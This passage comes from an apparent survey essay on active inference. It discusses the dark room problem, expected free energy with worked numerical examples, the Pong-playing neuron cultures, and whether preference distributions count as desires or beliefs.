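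Sun and Firestone also imagine a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature comfortable. The room meets every bodily expectation, yet most people would still want to leave. This is a problem for anyone who derives all of an agent's priors from what its body needs. A defender of this view can add expectations about seeing friends or going for walks, but must support each one with some evidence besides the fact that people do these things.

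Predictions of bad outcomes raise a different difficulty. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make them drink more and lead their friends, who now expect it too, to encourage them.

Van de Cruys and colleagues offer part of an answer by holding that precise predictions about the body's own movements drive action. A forecast about the evening isn't a prediction of this kind, so it needn't make anyone lift a glass. But this doesn't explain why the person takes steps to prevent the forecast from coming true. To take those steps, the person has to compare the evening they foresee with one they would prefer.

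### Progress, planning and decay

Van de Cruys and colleagues also suggest that people are drawn to situations in which they expect their errors to fall. In the dark room, error is already close to zero, so it can barely fall. Suppose that learning to juggle would reduce someone's error from 10 to 4 in an hour, while sitting in the dark would keep it at 0. Juggling offers more progress but also more error throughout the hour. An agent that prefers to juggle is therefore not just minimising momentary error, so the proposal avoids the objection by giving the agent a different aim.

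Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), justify a similar aim by its long-term effect on error. Leaving the room increases error for a while, but what the agent learns outside can reduce its errors later. Their agents choose plans by expected free energy, which includes a reward for gaining information. An agent that stays in a familiar dark room gets no such reward, because it has nothing left to learn there.

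This gives the agent a reason to explore that minimising momentary error did not. However, an agent that was certain to spend its whole life in the room would have no future errors for exploration to prevent. Expected free energy would still favour exploring, because it rewards information whether or not the agent will ever use it, but then reducing long-run error can't be what justifies curiosity. If reducing long-run error is the justification, the agent must already expect to spend time elsewhere, and Seth and colleagues are again relying on priors about its usual conditions.

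Sun and Firestone ask whether the long run means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, and people who reread a poem they know well. Neither the trip nor the rereading seems likely to improve anyone's future predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework, to be judged by the testable hypotheses it generates, such as models of eye movements. That is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it gives up the claim to explain everything about the mind, which is the claim Sun and Firestone were criticising.

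*Cultivating creativity* (2023) places part of the answer in the environment. People build artistic, scientific and technical worlds that keep changing what they have to predict, so even a brain that minimises error has to keep exploring. This could explain why exploration continues in a changing culture. It is less clear why people whose brains minimise error would build such demanding surroundings, or choose them over easier ones.

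Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, reject the earlier appeal to optimism. They argue that someone who sought out a dark room would also expect to occupy their characteristic states, and that this expectation isn't optimistic. On their account, the agent leaves because it expects volatility to increase. Everything that maintains an organism eventually decays, so the longer the agent stays in the room, the less it trusts its prediction that all will stay well. It moves on in the hope that somewhere else will be safe for a bit longer.

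Expecting decay could get an agent out of the Homeostatic Room, where its bodily needs are met. But if the room is stable, an agent that learns from experience should come to trust it more. Fisher and Hohwy need the expectation of decay to persist despite a long run of evidence against it, so it would have to be another stubborn prediction. It would also make the agent restless in a pleasant garden, and it doesn't explain why people leave dark rooms so much sooner than gardens.

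### Klein on mechanisms

In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that solutions to the dark room problem within predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. A long list of exceptions, like the one in the contaminated water example, could make a solution intractable. Klein allows that the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms.

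An idealised model can still be useful, as a frictionless plane is in physics, but it doesn't identify the process that makes a thirsty animal get up. Klein is fairly optimistic about this, because real organisms could roughly conform to the principle while having many kinds of motivational states, including ones that depend on the body and its surroundings. His conclusion is compatible with Friston's answer about the creature's usual conditions, but it means that answer explains much less.

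Klein (2020) raises a concern about speed in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished note on Sun and Firestone's article. When a lion approaches, an animal needs an answer quickly, but a brain that sends forward only prediction errors has to keep revising its guess until the error disappears.

Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only whether the brain's guess was right, the brain has to guess one object at a time. With 1,024 equally likely objects, this would take about 500 guesses on average. A richer signal could convey the whole difference between the guess and the elephant, but that takes as much information as describing the elephant, so the brain could just send the description instead.

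The example is deliberately extreme. When most of a prediction is right, most of the error is zero, and sending only the error can save a lot of capacity. Klein accepts that predictive models succeed in some areas, including vision and motor control. He thinks their advantages depend on the task, so success there doesn't show that motivation works the same way.

### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment closest to the dark room. The researchers grew neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes, then connected the chip to a simple version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to intercept a ball. The location and rate of electrical pulses indicated where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle up or down. The researchers reasoned that if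 neurons minimise free energy, they should learn to avoid activity that leads to unpredictable input.

When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes fired together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses a second, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The main experiment included 101 sessions with 9 mouse cultures and 138 with 11 human ones. For both kinds of culture, the average number of hits per rally was significantly higher in minutes 6 to 20 than in the first five minutes. The control groups, such as a simulated paddle driven by random noise, did not improve. The human cultures started out worse than most of the controls, which made their improvement look larger, but both kinds of culture outperformed every control group in the later period.

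A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. All three groups still received information about the ball's position.

| Condition | Sample | Feedback | Change in rally length during a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | 27 | Regular burst after a hit; unpredictable stimulation and a random restart after a miss | Significant increase |
| Silent | 17 | A period of silence instead of the feedback signals, then a random restart | No significant increase |
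| No feedback | 15 | None; after a miss the ball bounced and play continued | No significant increase |

Kagan and colleagues measured rally length relative to rest sessions, in which the neurons received no information about the game. The increase in the stimulus condition was about 7.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the later period, the silent group also did better than the group with no feedback, though by less.

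Silence is about as predictable as input can be. If neurons preferred predictable input from moment to moment, silence after a miss should not have discouraged missing, and might even have encouraged it. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the silent group did better than the group with no feedback because the random restart made a miss unpredictable. This is plausible, but the silent condition combined silence with a random restart, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Restarting the ball in a fixed direction after the silence would have been a better test.

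Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a rough measure of surprise. It rose after unpredictable stimulation, as they had predicted, but it rose even more after silence. If neurons learn to avoid whatever causes such a rise, the silent group should have learned at least as well as the stimulus group. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy of the activity doesn't mirror the entropy of the input, and call their results supportive but not conclusive.

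A simpler explanation is also possible, because the signals for hits and misses differed in more than predictability. A hit produced about ten pulses in a tenth of a second, and a miss about twenty over four seconds. Rapid stimulation can strengthen connections between neurons, and a long irregular signal might disrupt them. Activity that led to hits would then become more common, whether or not the neurons predicted anything. Kagan and colleagues mention this possibility as a mechanism that could underlie the free energy account.

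An experimenter could test this by giving a rapid, irregular burst after each hit and a slow, perfectly regular signal after each miss. The neurons should get worse at Pong if predictability matters most, but still improve if rapid stimulation matters most. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a forum post, argues that the original result is hard to explain without active inference. Active inference deserves some credit for suggesting in advance that this feedback would work, but the strengthening of connections could explain the same result.

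Much of the published criticism was about the word "sentience". Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) challenged the claim that the neurons showed intelligent and sentient behaviour in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter by 30 scientists. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones welcomed the research but described the results as simple circuit responses. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, which their original paper defined as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. The neurons may well be sentient in that sense, but this doesn't imply that they feel anything, or that unpredictability is what they learned to avoid.

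A 2025 follow-up, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares cultures in the same system with deep reinforcement learning, in which artificial neural networks learn from rewards. Comparing how efficiently the two learn can't show whether the neurons were responding to the pulses' predictability or their rate.

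## Preferences kept apart from forecasts

Someone who takes less cash out with them because they expect to drink too much this evening is comparing a forecast with a preference. An agent with a single set of optimistic predictions could not make that comparison. Many models in active inference therefore use two distributions. One forecasts the outcomes of each plan. The other, the preference distribution, gives a high probability to outcomes the agent favours, and the agent uses it only to score plans.

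Keeping preferences apart from forecasts also helps with the contaminated water. A person who hears the warning changes their forecast of what drinking will do to them but still prefers to stay well. Drinking then gets a bad score without the person having to revise anything that resisted revision.

### Scoring a plan

In these models a plan, or policy, is a sequence of actions, and researchers label the parts of the model with letters. A contains the probability of each observation given each hidden state. B contains the probability of each next state given the current state and action. C is the preference distribution. Da Costa and colleagues add D, the probabilities of the initial state. The agent calculates its forecasts from A, B and D, without using C.

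The score is called expected free energy, or G. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, derive it from variational free energy in two steps. They average over the observations the plan would probably produce, because these haven't happened yet, and they replace the model's ordinary expectations about those observations with C. The score is then

G = KL[Q(o | π) || C(o)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)]

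Here π is the plan, Q(o | π) is the forecast of observations under that plan, and H is entropy, the average surprisal of a distribution. A lower score is better. The first term, risk, measures how far the forecast is from the preferences. The second, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state.

Sajid and colleagues also report an argument for why an agent should use such a score. An active inference agent must expect to choose plans that minimise free energy, because otherwise it would choose other plans and would not be an active inference agent. They accept that this argument doesn't determine how to define free energy for future observations, so on their account the definition of G is partly a modelling choice. They keep the ambiguity term partly because they want to model curious agents, and a rival definition without it produces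 agents that don't seek information.

Suppose a hungry animal can stay where it is or leave. C gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food 0.1. The animal forecasts a 0.1 chance of food if it stays and 0.6 if it leaves. It will know for certain whether it has found food, so ambiguity is zero. The risk of staying is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76 nats, and the same calculation for leaving gives 0.31 nats.

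The agent converts these scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which makes each plan's probability proportional to e^(-γG), where the precision γ determines how strongly the scores affect the choice. The animal leaves about 81% of the time if γ is 1 and 99.7% of the time if γ is 4. Its forecast of food if it stays remains an accurate 0.1 throughout. This animal can act without overestimating anything, unlike the cold animal with an optimistic prior, which had to overestimate its temperature.

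Ambiguity matters when observations are less reliable. If the animal left at dusk, it might misjudge one time in five whether there was food. Its chance of seeming to find food would be 0.56, which gives a risk of 0.39 nats, and ambiguity would add another 0.50. Leaving in daylight is therefore the better plan. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports a different effect in a simulated food-seeker, where minimising ambiguity draws the agent towards the places where food might be, because it can best resolve its uncertainty there.

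### Preferring a gamble

Writing preferences as probabilities has an odd consequence. Suppose the animal has two more plans, one that makes food certain and one that gives a 0.9 chance of it.

| Plan | Forecast of food | Risk (nats) | Expected log preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.1 | 1.76 | -2.08 |
| Leave | 0.6 | 0.31 | -0.98 |
| Gamble | 0.9 | 0 | -0.33 |
| Certain food | 1.0 | 0.105 | -0.105 |

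The gamble has no risk, in this technical sense, because its forecast matches C exactly. Certain food has a risk of 0.105, so the animal slightly prefers the gamble. With γ at 1, it would choose the gamble over certain food 53% of the time. The last column is the average of ln C(o) over the outcomes the animal forecasts. Higher is better in that column, and certain food ranks first.

Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, calls the two kinds of score "divergence objectives" and "evidence objectives". An agent with a divergence objective tries to match the whole preferred distribution, while one with an evidence objective tries to reach the most preferred outcome. The objectives differ by the entropy of the forecast, which lowers risk but is not part of expected log preference. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*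 (2020) treats this reward for varied input as an inherent part of the objective rather than a device added to encourage exploration.

In the food example, this entropy equals the information the animal expects to gain. The gamble offers 0.33 nats of information about whether there will be food, but only because the gamble made the food uncertain. The animal has no later use for this information.

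People do something similar in experiments. If a light is red on 70% of trials and green on the rest, many people guess red about 70% of the time. They are right on 58% of trials, whereas always guessing red would make them right on 70%. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) attributes this habit, called probability matching, to minimising a divergence, and acknowledges that it is slightly worse than maximising utility when there is nothing to explore. The explanation is reasonable, but the habit is weak evidence for it, since people looking for patterns in the lights might behave the same way.

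A modeller can reduce the oddity by making C more extreme. If C gave food a probability of 0.999, certain food would have a risk of 0.001 nats and the gamble 0.37 nats, so the animal would choose certain food. But the gap between staying and leaving would also grow, from 1.45 nats to 3.80. A single number in C sets both how strongly the animal prefers food and how often it should ideally get it, so the modeller can't adjust one without the other.

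If the animal's preferences gave food a probability of 1, every plan with any chance of failure would have infinite risk, so the animal could no longer rank leaving above staying. *IncentRL* (2026) works through a similar case, with a forecast of 0.3 for the preferred outcome and 0.7 for an outcome with a preference of zero. Changing the preferences to 0.999 and 0.001 gives a finite risk of 4.22 nats, but the paper stresses that this changes the agent's objective.

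In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues argue that the risk term makes agents cautious because it steers them away from outcomes their preferences make improbable. It does steer the animal away from staying, which has a 90% chance of hunger. But it also penalises an animal for eliminating the last 10% chance of hunger, because C allows for that much.

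### Is the model biased?

Control as inference, which comes from reinforcement learning, also treats choosing as an inference problem. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare it with active inference in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* and conclude that the two differ mainly in where they encode value.

Control as inference keeps a veridical model, one meant only to describe how the world works, and adds a separate variable for whether each moment was "optimal". The probability that a moment was optimal is e raised to the power of the reward, so it rises with the reward. The agent then infers which actions it would be taking if every moment were optimal.

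The separate variable alone doesn't keep forecasts accurate. Suppose a moment has a 90% chance of being optimal if there is food and a 10% chance if there isn't. If the animal leaves and assumes the result is optimal, the probability of food rises from 60% to 93%. An animal that used this as its forecast would greatly overestimate its chance of finding food. Millidge and colleagues prevent this by requiring the agent's beliefs about what follows an action to match its model of the world, and they note that agents without this restriction tend to take too many risks. With the restriction, the expected log probability of being optimal equals the value in the last column of the table, so the animal prefers certain food to the gamble. However, control as inference has no reward for gaining information, so its agents explore only at random.

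Millidge and colleagues argue that active inference contaminates an accurate model with value. In their view, the agent has a biased model that predicts its preferences will be fulfilled, rather than an unbiased one that predicts likely consequences.

This describes the cold animal well, because its prior of 37°C was both its expectation and its goal, but it is only partly true of the hungry animal. The equations that Millidge and colleagues give for active inference contain two distributions over future observations. One is a forecast for each plan, and the other is a biased prior, C. The hungry animal's forecast of 0.1 for staying doesn't depend on C. The agent therefore uses a biased distribution to score its plans, but its forecasts don't have to be biased.

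Some confusion comes from using "model" for both preferences and forecasts. In their 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues write that minimising variational free energy makes the generative model a good predictor of its environment, and that the model may include an optimism bias. Both claims can be true if the predictions come from A (the likelihood) and B (the transition probabilities), and the bias is in C (the preferences).

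If the agent let C into perception, its preferences would distort its beliefs about what is there. Suppose the animal leaves at dusk and the place it reaches looks empty. Starting from its forecast of 0.6, it should put the chance of food at 27%. If it started from C's 0.9 instead, it would put the chance at 69% and might search an empty patch for hours. Putting the bias in A would be worse, because the agent would then have no accurate record of which observations each state produces. Millidge and colleagues show that this approach can still reproduce control as inference when states are fully observable.

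Preferences can still affect forecasts in one legitimate way, by changing which plan the animal expects to choose. The animal expects to leave 81% of the time, so before it chooses, its overall forecast of food is about 50%, compared with 35% if it were equally likely to stay or leave. The forecast is higher because of C, but it is also correct if the animal does choose plans with those probabilities.

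### Where preferences come from

The scoring works for any C, including one that favours starvation, so the account needs to explain why an agent has the preferences it does. Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, find it reasonable to assume that evolution and experience shape the preferences of living things. Artificial agents have no evolutionary history, so researchers usually convert a task's rewards into preferences or have the agent learn them from expert demonstrations. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) explains that, to convert rewards, C can be made proportional to e raised to the power of the reward. In the food example, C makes food nine times as probable as no food, which corresponds to a difference in reward of ln 9, or about 2.2.

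Ovalle and Lucas tried deriving preferences from a different source, a signal of whether the agent is still going. Their agent played Flappy Bird, a video game in which a bird must keep flapping to stay in the air and steer through gaps between pipes. They withheld the game's rewards and gave the agent a reading of 1 while it was in the game and 0 when it wasn't. The agent estimated its preferences from how often it had recently received each reading.

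At first the bird survived for roughly 19 to 62 time steps without any skill, long enough for 1s to dominate its record. If it had recorded 1 forty times and 0 once, for example, another 0 would have a surprisal of 3.7 nats and another 1 only 0.02 nats. The bird therefore acted to keep receiving 1s, and its preference for them strengthened as it improved. This shows how a preference for survival can develop from a signal that initially has no value. But Ovalle and Lucas chose which signal the bird would monitor, and they acknowledge that there is no established way to decide what an artificial agent's internal condition should consist of.

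If an agent learns its preferences from ordinary outcomes, it can come to prefer familiar outcomes that don't benefit it. Sajid and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a frozen lake, a three-by-three grid containing a frisbee and a hole. When they specified the preferences themselves, they made the frisbee about 3,000 (e^8) times as probable as the hole, and the agent found the frisbee in nearly every episode. When they swapped the frisbee and the hole, the agent recovered after one episode, while the reinforcement learning agents took around 40 after the first swap. The active inference agent had an advantage because it only had to change its belief about where the frisbee was, not its preference for it. But the comparison was uneven because its model already included both possible layouts, and Sajid and colleagues accept that a better-equipped reinforcement learning agent might do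 as well.

With its original preferences removed, the agent then learned new ones by counting outcomes. It began with equal counts for all outcomes and added to an outcome's count each time it encountered that outcome. Some agents happened to fall into the hole first, fell in repeatedly and came to prefer it. In simulations where the agent also had to learn about its surroundings, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. Agents that repeatedly happened to find the frisbee came to prefer it.

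Sajid and colleagues regard the hole-seekers as successful because they behave consistently over time. That view is easier to accept when the hole is harmless and each episode starts afresh. Suppose the hungry animal learned C in the same way, starting with a count of one for food and one for no food. After 20 days with food on only two of them, C would give food a probability of 3/22, or 0.14. Staying would then have a risk of 0.006 nats and leaving 0.58, so the animal would choose to stay and keep starving. Its preferences would still be a separate part of the model, but they would now summarise what usually happens to it.

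In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) gave agents with neural networks a similar ability. The agents first learned how their surroundings worked, then learned preferences without any rewards. On a larger frozen lake that never changed, they settled into a small area and grew more confident that they preferred it. They explored most when the layout changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they stopped exploring and headed for one of two familiar locations.

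In a simulated room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, these agents came to prefer looking at the walls. If they started next to one, they stayed there. This is close to staying in the dark room. Expected free energy includes a reward for information, but these agents still behaved this way because their learned preferences assigned high probability to a dull view.

### Soft, hard and shaped goals

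Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that researchers have paid little attention to how they specify preferences. They compared four ways of doing so, using hard or soft goals, each with or without goal shaping. Agents had to get from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right. A hard goal put nearly all the preference on one tile, while a soft goal spread it over several tiles, with more on those nearer the target. Goal shaping gave the agent a separate preference for each time step, marking out a route. Ten agents of each kind had 200 episodes to learn.

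| Preferences | Reaching the final tile |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | Every agent in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, unshaped | Sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |
| Hard, unshaped | Smaller drop around episode 50, but marginally less successful overall |

The shaped agents kept to one route and learned less about the rest of the grid, while the unshaped agents eventually found all six shortest routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this could make the unshaped agents more robust if something blocked a route, though they didn't test it.

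The unshaped agents also scored some plans that would fail above plans that would work, because they had rarely tried the failing plans and didn't know where they led. Suppose C gives the final tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight 0.01. A plan that seems equally likely to lead to any tile has a risk of 1.9 nats per step, or 7.6 over four steps. A plan known to work passes through three other tiles first, at 4.6 nats each, and the final tile adds about 0.1, for a total of 13.9. The agent therefore prefers the plan it knows less about, much as the hungry animal preferred the gamble.

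Torresan and colleagues see some benefit in this, because trying such a plan shows the agent where it leads. The agents added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with each action and took the action with the highest total, instead of simply following the plan with the best score. The action they took was usually a correct one. In the shaped agents with hard goals, each step of the intended route matched that step's preference, so the problem didn't arise.

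An artificial agent built in this way inherits its goals from whoever specifies C, along with any mistakes they make. Torresan and colleagues consider specifying C effectively the same as designing a reward function. Designers can avoid this work by letting the agent learn C, but they also give up control, so Sajid and colleagues (2021) advise against using their method for autonomous vehicles. Da Costa and colleagues propose that artificial agents could instead infer people's models of the world and act on the preferences in those models. Such an agent would have to work out which of a person's expectations are preferences, since someone who expects a long commute every day may not want one.

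## Whether desire is a kind of belief

A person who expects a long commute may not want one, which suggests that expecting and wanting are different states. Several proponents of active inference nevertheless hold that desires are a kind of belief. The case for this identity thesis can be put as a short argument:

1. Every state that motivates an agent in these models is a probability distribution.
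2. A probability distribution is a belief.
3. An agent's desires are states that motivate it, so its desires are beliefs.

The argument works only if "belief" means the same thing throughout. In Bayesian statistics, any probability distribution over possible states counts as a belief by definition. In ordinary usage, a belief is something a person ought to give up if it turns out to be inaccurate, and some distributions don't meet that condition.

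Suppose an engineer sets a slot machine to pay out on 5% of plays, and a gambler estimates the payout rate at 5%. They have the same distribution in mind. If the machine then pays out on 80 of the next 1,000 plays, the gambler should raise the estimate, whereas the engineer should adjust the machine, so only the gambler's 5% is a belief in the ordinary sense.

### The Humean view

Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit because a mismatch with the world is a reason to change the belief, while a desire has a world-to-mind one because a mismatch is a reason to change the world.

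The Humean theory of motivation holds that beliefs and desires are distinct and that only desires move people to act. Someone who picks up an umbrella believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry, and neither state alone would explain the action. Junker and colleagues use "desire" broadly, to cover hunger and liking but also approval, or the judgement that an action is one's duty. An account of hunger alone would leave out much of what motivates people.

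Anti-Humeans can accept that there are two directions of fit and deny only that each belongs to a separate kind of state. Dewhurst, in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, notes that Andy Clark compares predictions to what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe the world and direct action at the same time. For example, when a manager tells a new employee that the office opens at nine, the remark both informs the employee of the opening time and instructs them to be there.

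### The desert landscape

In 2013, Clark described a "desert landscape" view of the mind, in which there are no goals or reward signals as such, only expectations that shape perception and action. He resisted the view, but according to Junker and colleagues, Friston has at least sometimes endorsed it. Yon and colleagues illustrate it with a hungry rat that presses a lever for food. We would normally say that the rat wants food and believes the lever will provide it. On the desert view, the rat presses the lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry.

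This could mean either that there are no desires or that desires exist and are predictions. The two claims are incompatible, just as "water is H₂O" is incompatible with "there is no water". Friston and colleagues came close to the first in 2011, when they wrote that active inference does not invoke any "desired consequences". Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark stated the second in 2020, writing that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

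Clark defends the second claim at length in *Beyond desire* (2020). He argues that desires emerge from webs of prior beliefs that shape an agent's predictions, some of which cause actions. A single construct therefore serves as both belief and desire. Junker and colleagues explain that, in his account, a motivating prediction is counterfactual, meaning it concerns what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way. Someone who wants coffee predicts its taste, finds that it is absent, and removes the mismatch by making a cup.

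More recently, Krupnik (2025) defends this view in *Born to act*, calling the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary. He defines desire as a hierarchy of inferences, from how the agent's feelings are changing down to the precision of particular plans.

Dewhurst points out that this picture reverses the usual order of explanation. We normally suppose that a desire leads to behaviour, which leads to an outcome the person expected. In predictive processing, the family of theories on which the brain works by minimising prediction error, the prediction of the outcome comes first and causes the behaviour. Desire then seems to be only a feeling that accompanies the process. But on the ordinary view, too, a thirsty person has a drink in mind before reaching for the glass. If a prediction represents the drink in advance and causes the reaching, it functions as a desire, and we need not reduce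 desire to a by-product.

Predictions also don't fully match ordinary beliefs. Dewhurst observes that we usually say people either believe it is raining or don't, whereas a predictive brain assigns rain a probability. Some of its predictions concern edges and gradients of light, which people rarely have beliefs about. Many philosophers accept that belief comes in degrees, so the point about probability is not a strong objection. The point about content is stronger, because a desire could then be a prediction without being anything we would normally call a belief.

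### Expecting one thing and wanting another

Suppose a couple planning an outdoor wedding think there is an 80% chance of rain, and badly want it to stay dry. If wanting a dry day meant giving it a high probability, they would have to give it both a low and a high probability, which no single distribution can do.

Yon and colleagues make the same objection about movement, arguing that one state cannot represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it to be holding a mug. *Active inference and speech motor control* applies the objection to speech, where speakers monitor the sounds they are making while still aiming for the sounds they intended.

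Clark could reply that the brain makes predictions at many levels and over many timescales. The couple might predict rain at one level and have a long-standing expectation of a dry wedding at another. This avoids the contradiction, but it leaves the couple with two states that have different probabilities for the same event, and only the first should change when the weather forecast does. That is very close to the distinction between belief and desire, even if both states are predictions.

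Yon and colleagues also cite evidence from psychiatry. People with an addiction may feel a strong compulsion to take a drug even when they expect it to be unrewarding, and expecting to like a drug seems to involve different mechanisms from wanting it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. Someone might check a lock for the tenth time while knowing that the door is locked.

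These cases are good evidence against explaining motivation by expected pleasure or usefulness. They are weaker evidence against the identity thesis, because its defenders can say that the person predicts with high precision that they will take the drug and also predicts that they won't enjoy it. Yon and colleagues describe "wanting" here in terms of expectations about one's future actions. The evidence suggests at least two mechanisms, but they could all be forms of prediction.

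A defender also has to explain what makes some predictions precise enough to motivate action. Junker and colleagues warn against supposing that the agent adjusts the precision of its predictions as it sees fit. That would explain the agent's choices by positing a smaller agent inside it, whose own choices would need explaining. It would also reintroduce desire, since the smaller agent would need a reason to favour one prediction over another.

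### When a model has separate desires

Junker and colleagues reject an assumption that both sides in this dispute tend to share, that predictive processing has only one kind of state. They distinguish models that rely only on optimistic priors from models that score plans against a preference distribution, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues.

In a model with only optimistic priors, such as the cold animal's, the same prior is both an expectation and a goal. The model has no separate state to call a desire, so Junker and colleagues agree that such models are anti-Humean.

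They argue that a preference distribution is different because of two features. First, the agent uses it as a benchmark, comparing the likely results of each plan with the results it prefers. Second, the preferences are independent of the agent's beliefs about how its surroundings work, so the agent can learn about the world without changing its preferences. They conclude that a state with these features is a desire, because it guides action and has a world-to-mind direction of fit.

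One example is an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue but doesn't know at first where each color is. As it explores, it finds only blue and correctly concludes that it lives in a blue world, but it still prefers red.

Suppose this agent had only one distribution, starting with a 90% expectation of red, equivalent to having seen red nine times and blue once. If it then saw blue 98 times, its expectation of red would fall to 9/108, or about 8%. It would have learned about its world but lost its attraction to red. As with the prediction about drinking water, a much firmer expectation would preserve the attraction, but the agent would then go on expecting red in a blue world. With two distributions, its forecast can fall to 8% while its preference stays at 90%.

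The agent's preference for red makes no difference as long as every plan leads to blue. But if a red patch appeared, the agent would go to it, while an agent with the same forecasts and a preference for blue would stay away. The two agents have the same information but behave differently, which supports the claim that the preference is a desire.

Storing preferences separately is not enough. An agent that learned its preferences by counting its observations, like the agents that came to prefer the hole in the frozen lake, would come to prefer blue. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village. It picks dishes at random, notices that it has eaten spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it is the kind of creature that enjoys spaghetti. It would be hard to explain how this agent could like one dish and expect another. Junker and colleagues conclude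 that preferences need their own learning rule, perhaps one borrowed from reinforcement learning.

This condition may be slightly too strict. Some people do come to like whatever they are used to, and we don't usually conclude that they have no desires. The spaghetti eater still uses its preference as a benchmark for choosing between the dishes on the menu, even though the preference isn't independent. Whether it has desires probably depends on whether its preferences and forecasts could differ. If the restaurant stopped serving spaghetti, for example, the agent would, for a while at least, expect risotto and still choose any plan that led to spaghetti.

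Junker and colleagues also argue that models with only optimistic priors struggle with other features of action. In the example of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands exactly between two equally attractive bales of hay. If the predictions of eating from each bale are equally precise, nothing in the model breaks the tie. This seems to me no more of a problem for optimistic priors than for a preference distribution, since two plans can also have equal scores. An agent that chooses between plans at random, in proportion to their scores, would pick a bale under either model.

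A better test is a dieter who is offered cake. With optimistic priors alone, she has to predict stubbornly that she won't eat it. With a preference distribution, she can recognise that the cake would satisfy a preference and still choose a plan that fits her diet. The second description is closer to how people experience temptation, although it doesn't explain why some of them give in.

Predictive processing is simpler than its rivals if it has only one kind of state, but it then leaves parts of motivation unexplained. Adding separate preferences lets it explain more, but makes it resemble reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory, which already represent probability and value separately.

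### Beliefs about what kind of creature one is

A defender of the identity thesis can say that a preference distribution is a belief about the agent itself. On this reading, a preference for a full stomach is the belief "given the kind of creature I am, I expect to be well fed". In their 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston similarly describe an agent's preference for a course of action as a belief about what it expects to do and encounter.

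Junker and colleagues answer that this misdescribes what preferences do in the models. A distribution's direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it, not on whether it is called a belief in the Bayesian sense. The distribution works as a desire if the agent chooses plans by comparing their outcomes with it and doesn't revise it when the world fails to match.

Their answer is persuasive, and considering what evidence would bear on such a belief strengthens it. The agent in the blue world has excellent evidence that creatures like it see blue. If its preference were a belief about its kind, it should revise that preference. Likewise, a man who knows that most people in his family lose their hearing by 70 should believe that he is the kind of creature that goes deaf, but he doesn't try to damage his hearing. Beliefs about one's kind can yield preferences only if one leaves out the typical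 outcomes that are unwelcome, and identifying those takes something like a desire.

One could reply that preferences are beliefs that natural selection fixed and that don't respond to an individual's evidence. The disagreement is then partly about words, because preferences and forecasts are the same kind of state if we classify them by mathematical form, but different kinds if we classify them by what they do. Classifying by what they do is more useful for explaining behaviour, because it lets us predict which state will change when the agent meets contrary evidence.

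The free energy principle does not require the desert view either. Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings of the principle. On the first, it describes a mechanism that every persisting thing must have, which might rule out desires. On the second, it is only the claim that such things behave as if they minimise free energy, which leaves open whether the mechanism includes desires. Junker and colleagues add that a model can use expected free energy to choose plans without any commitment to the wider principle.

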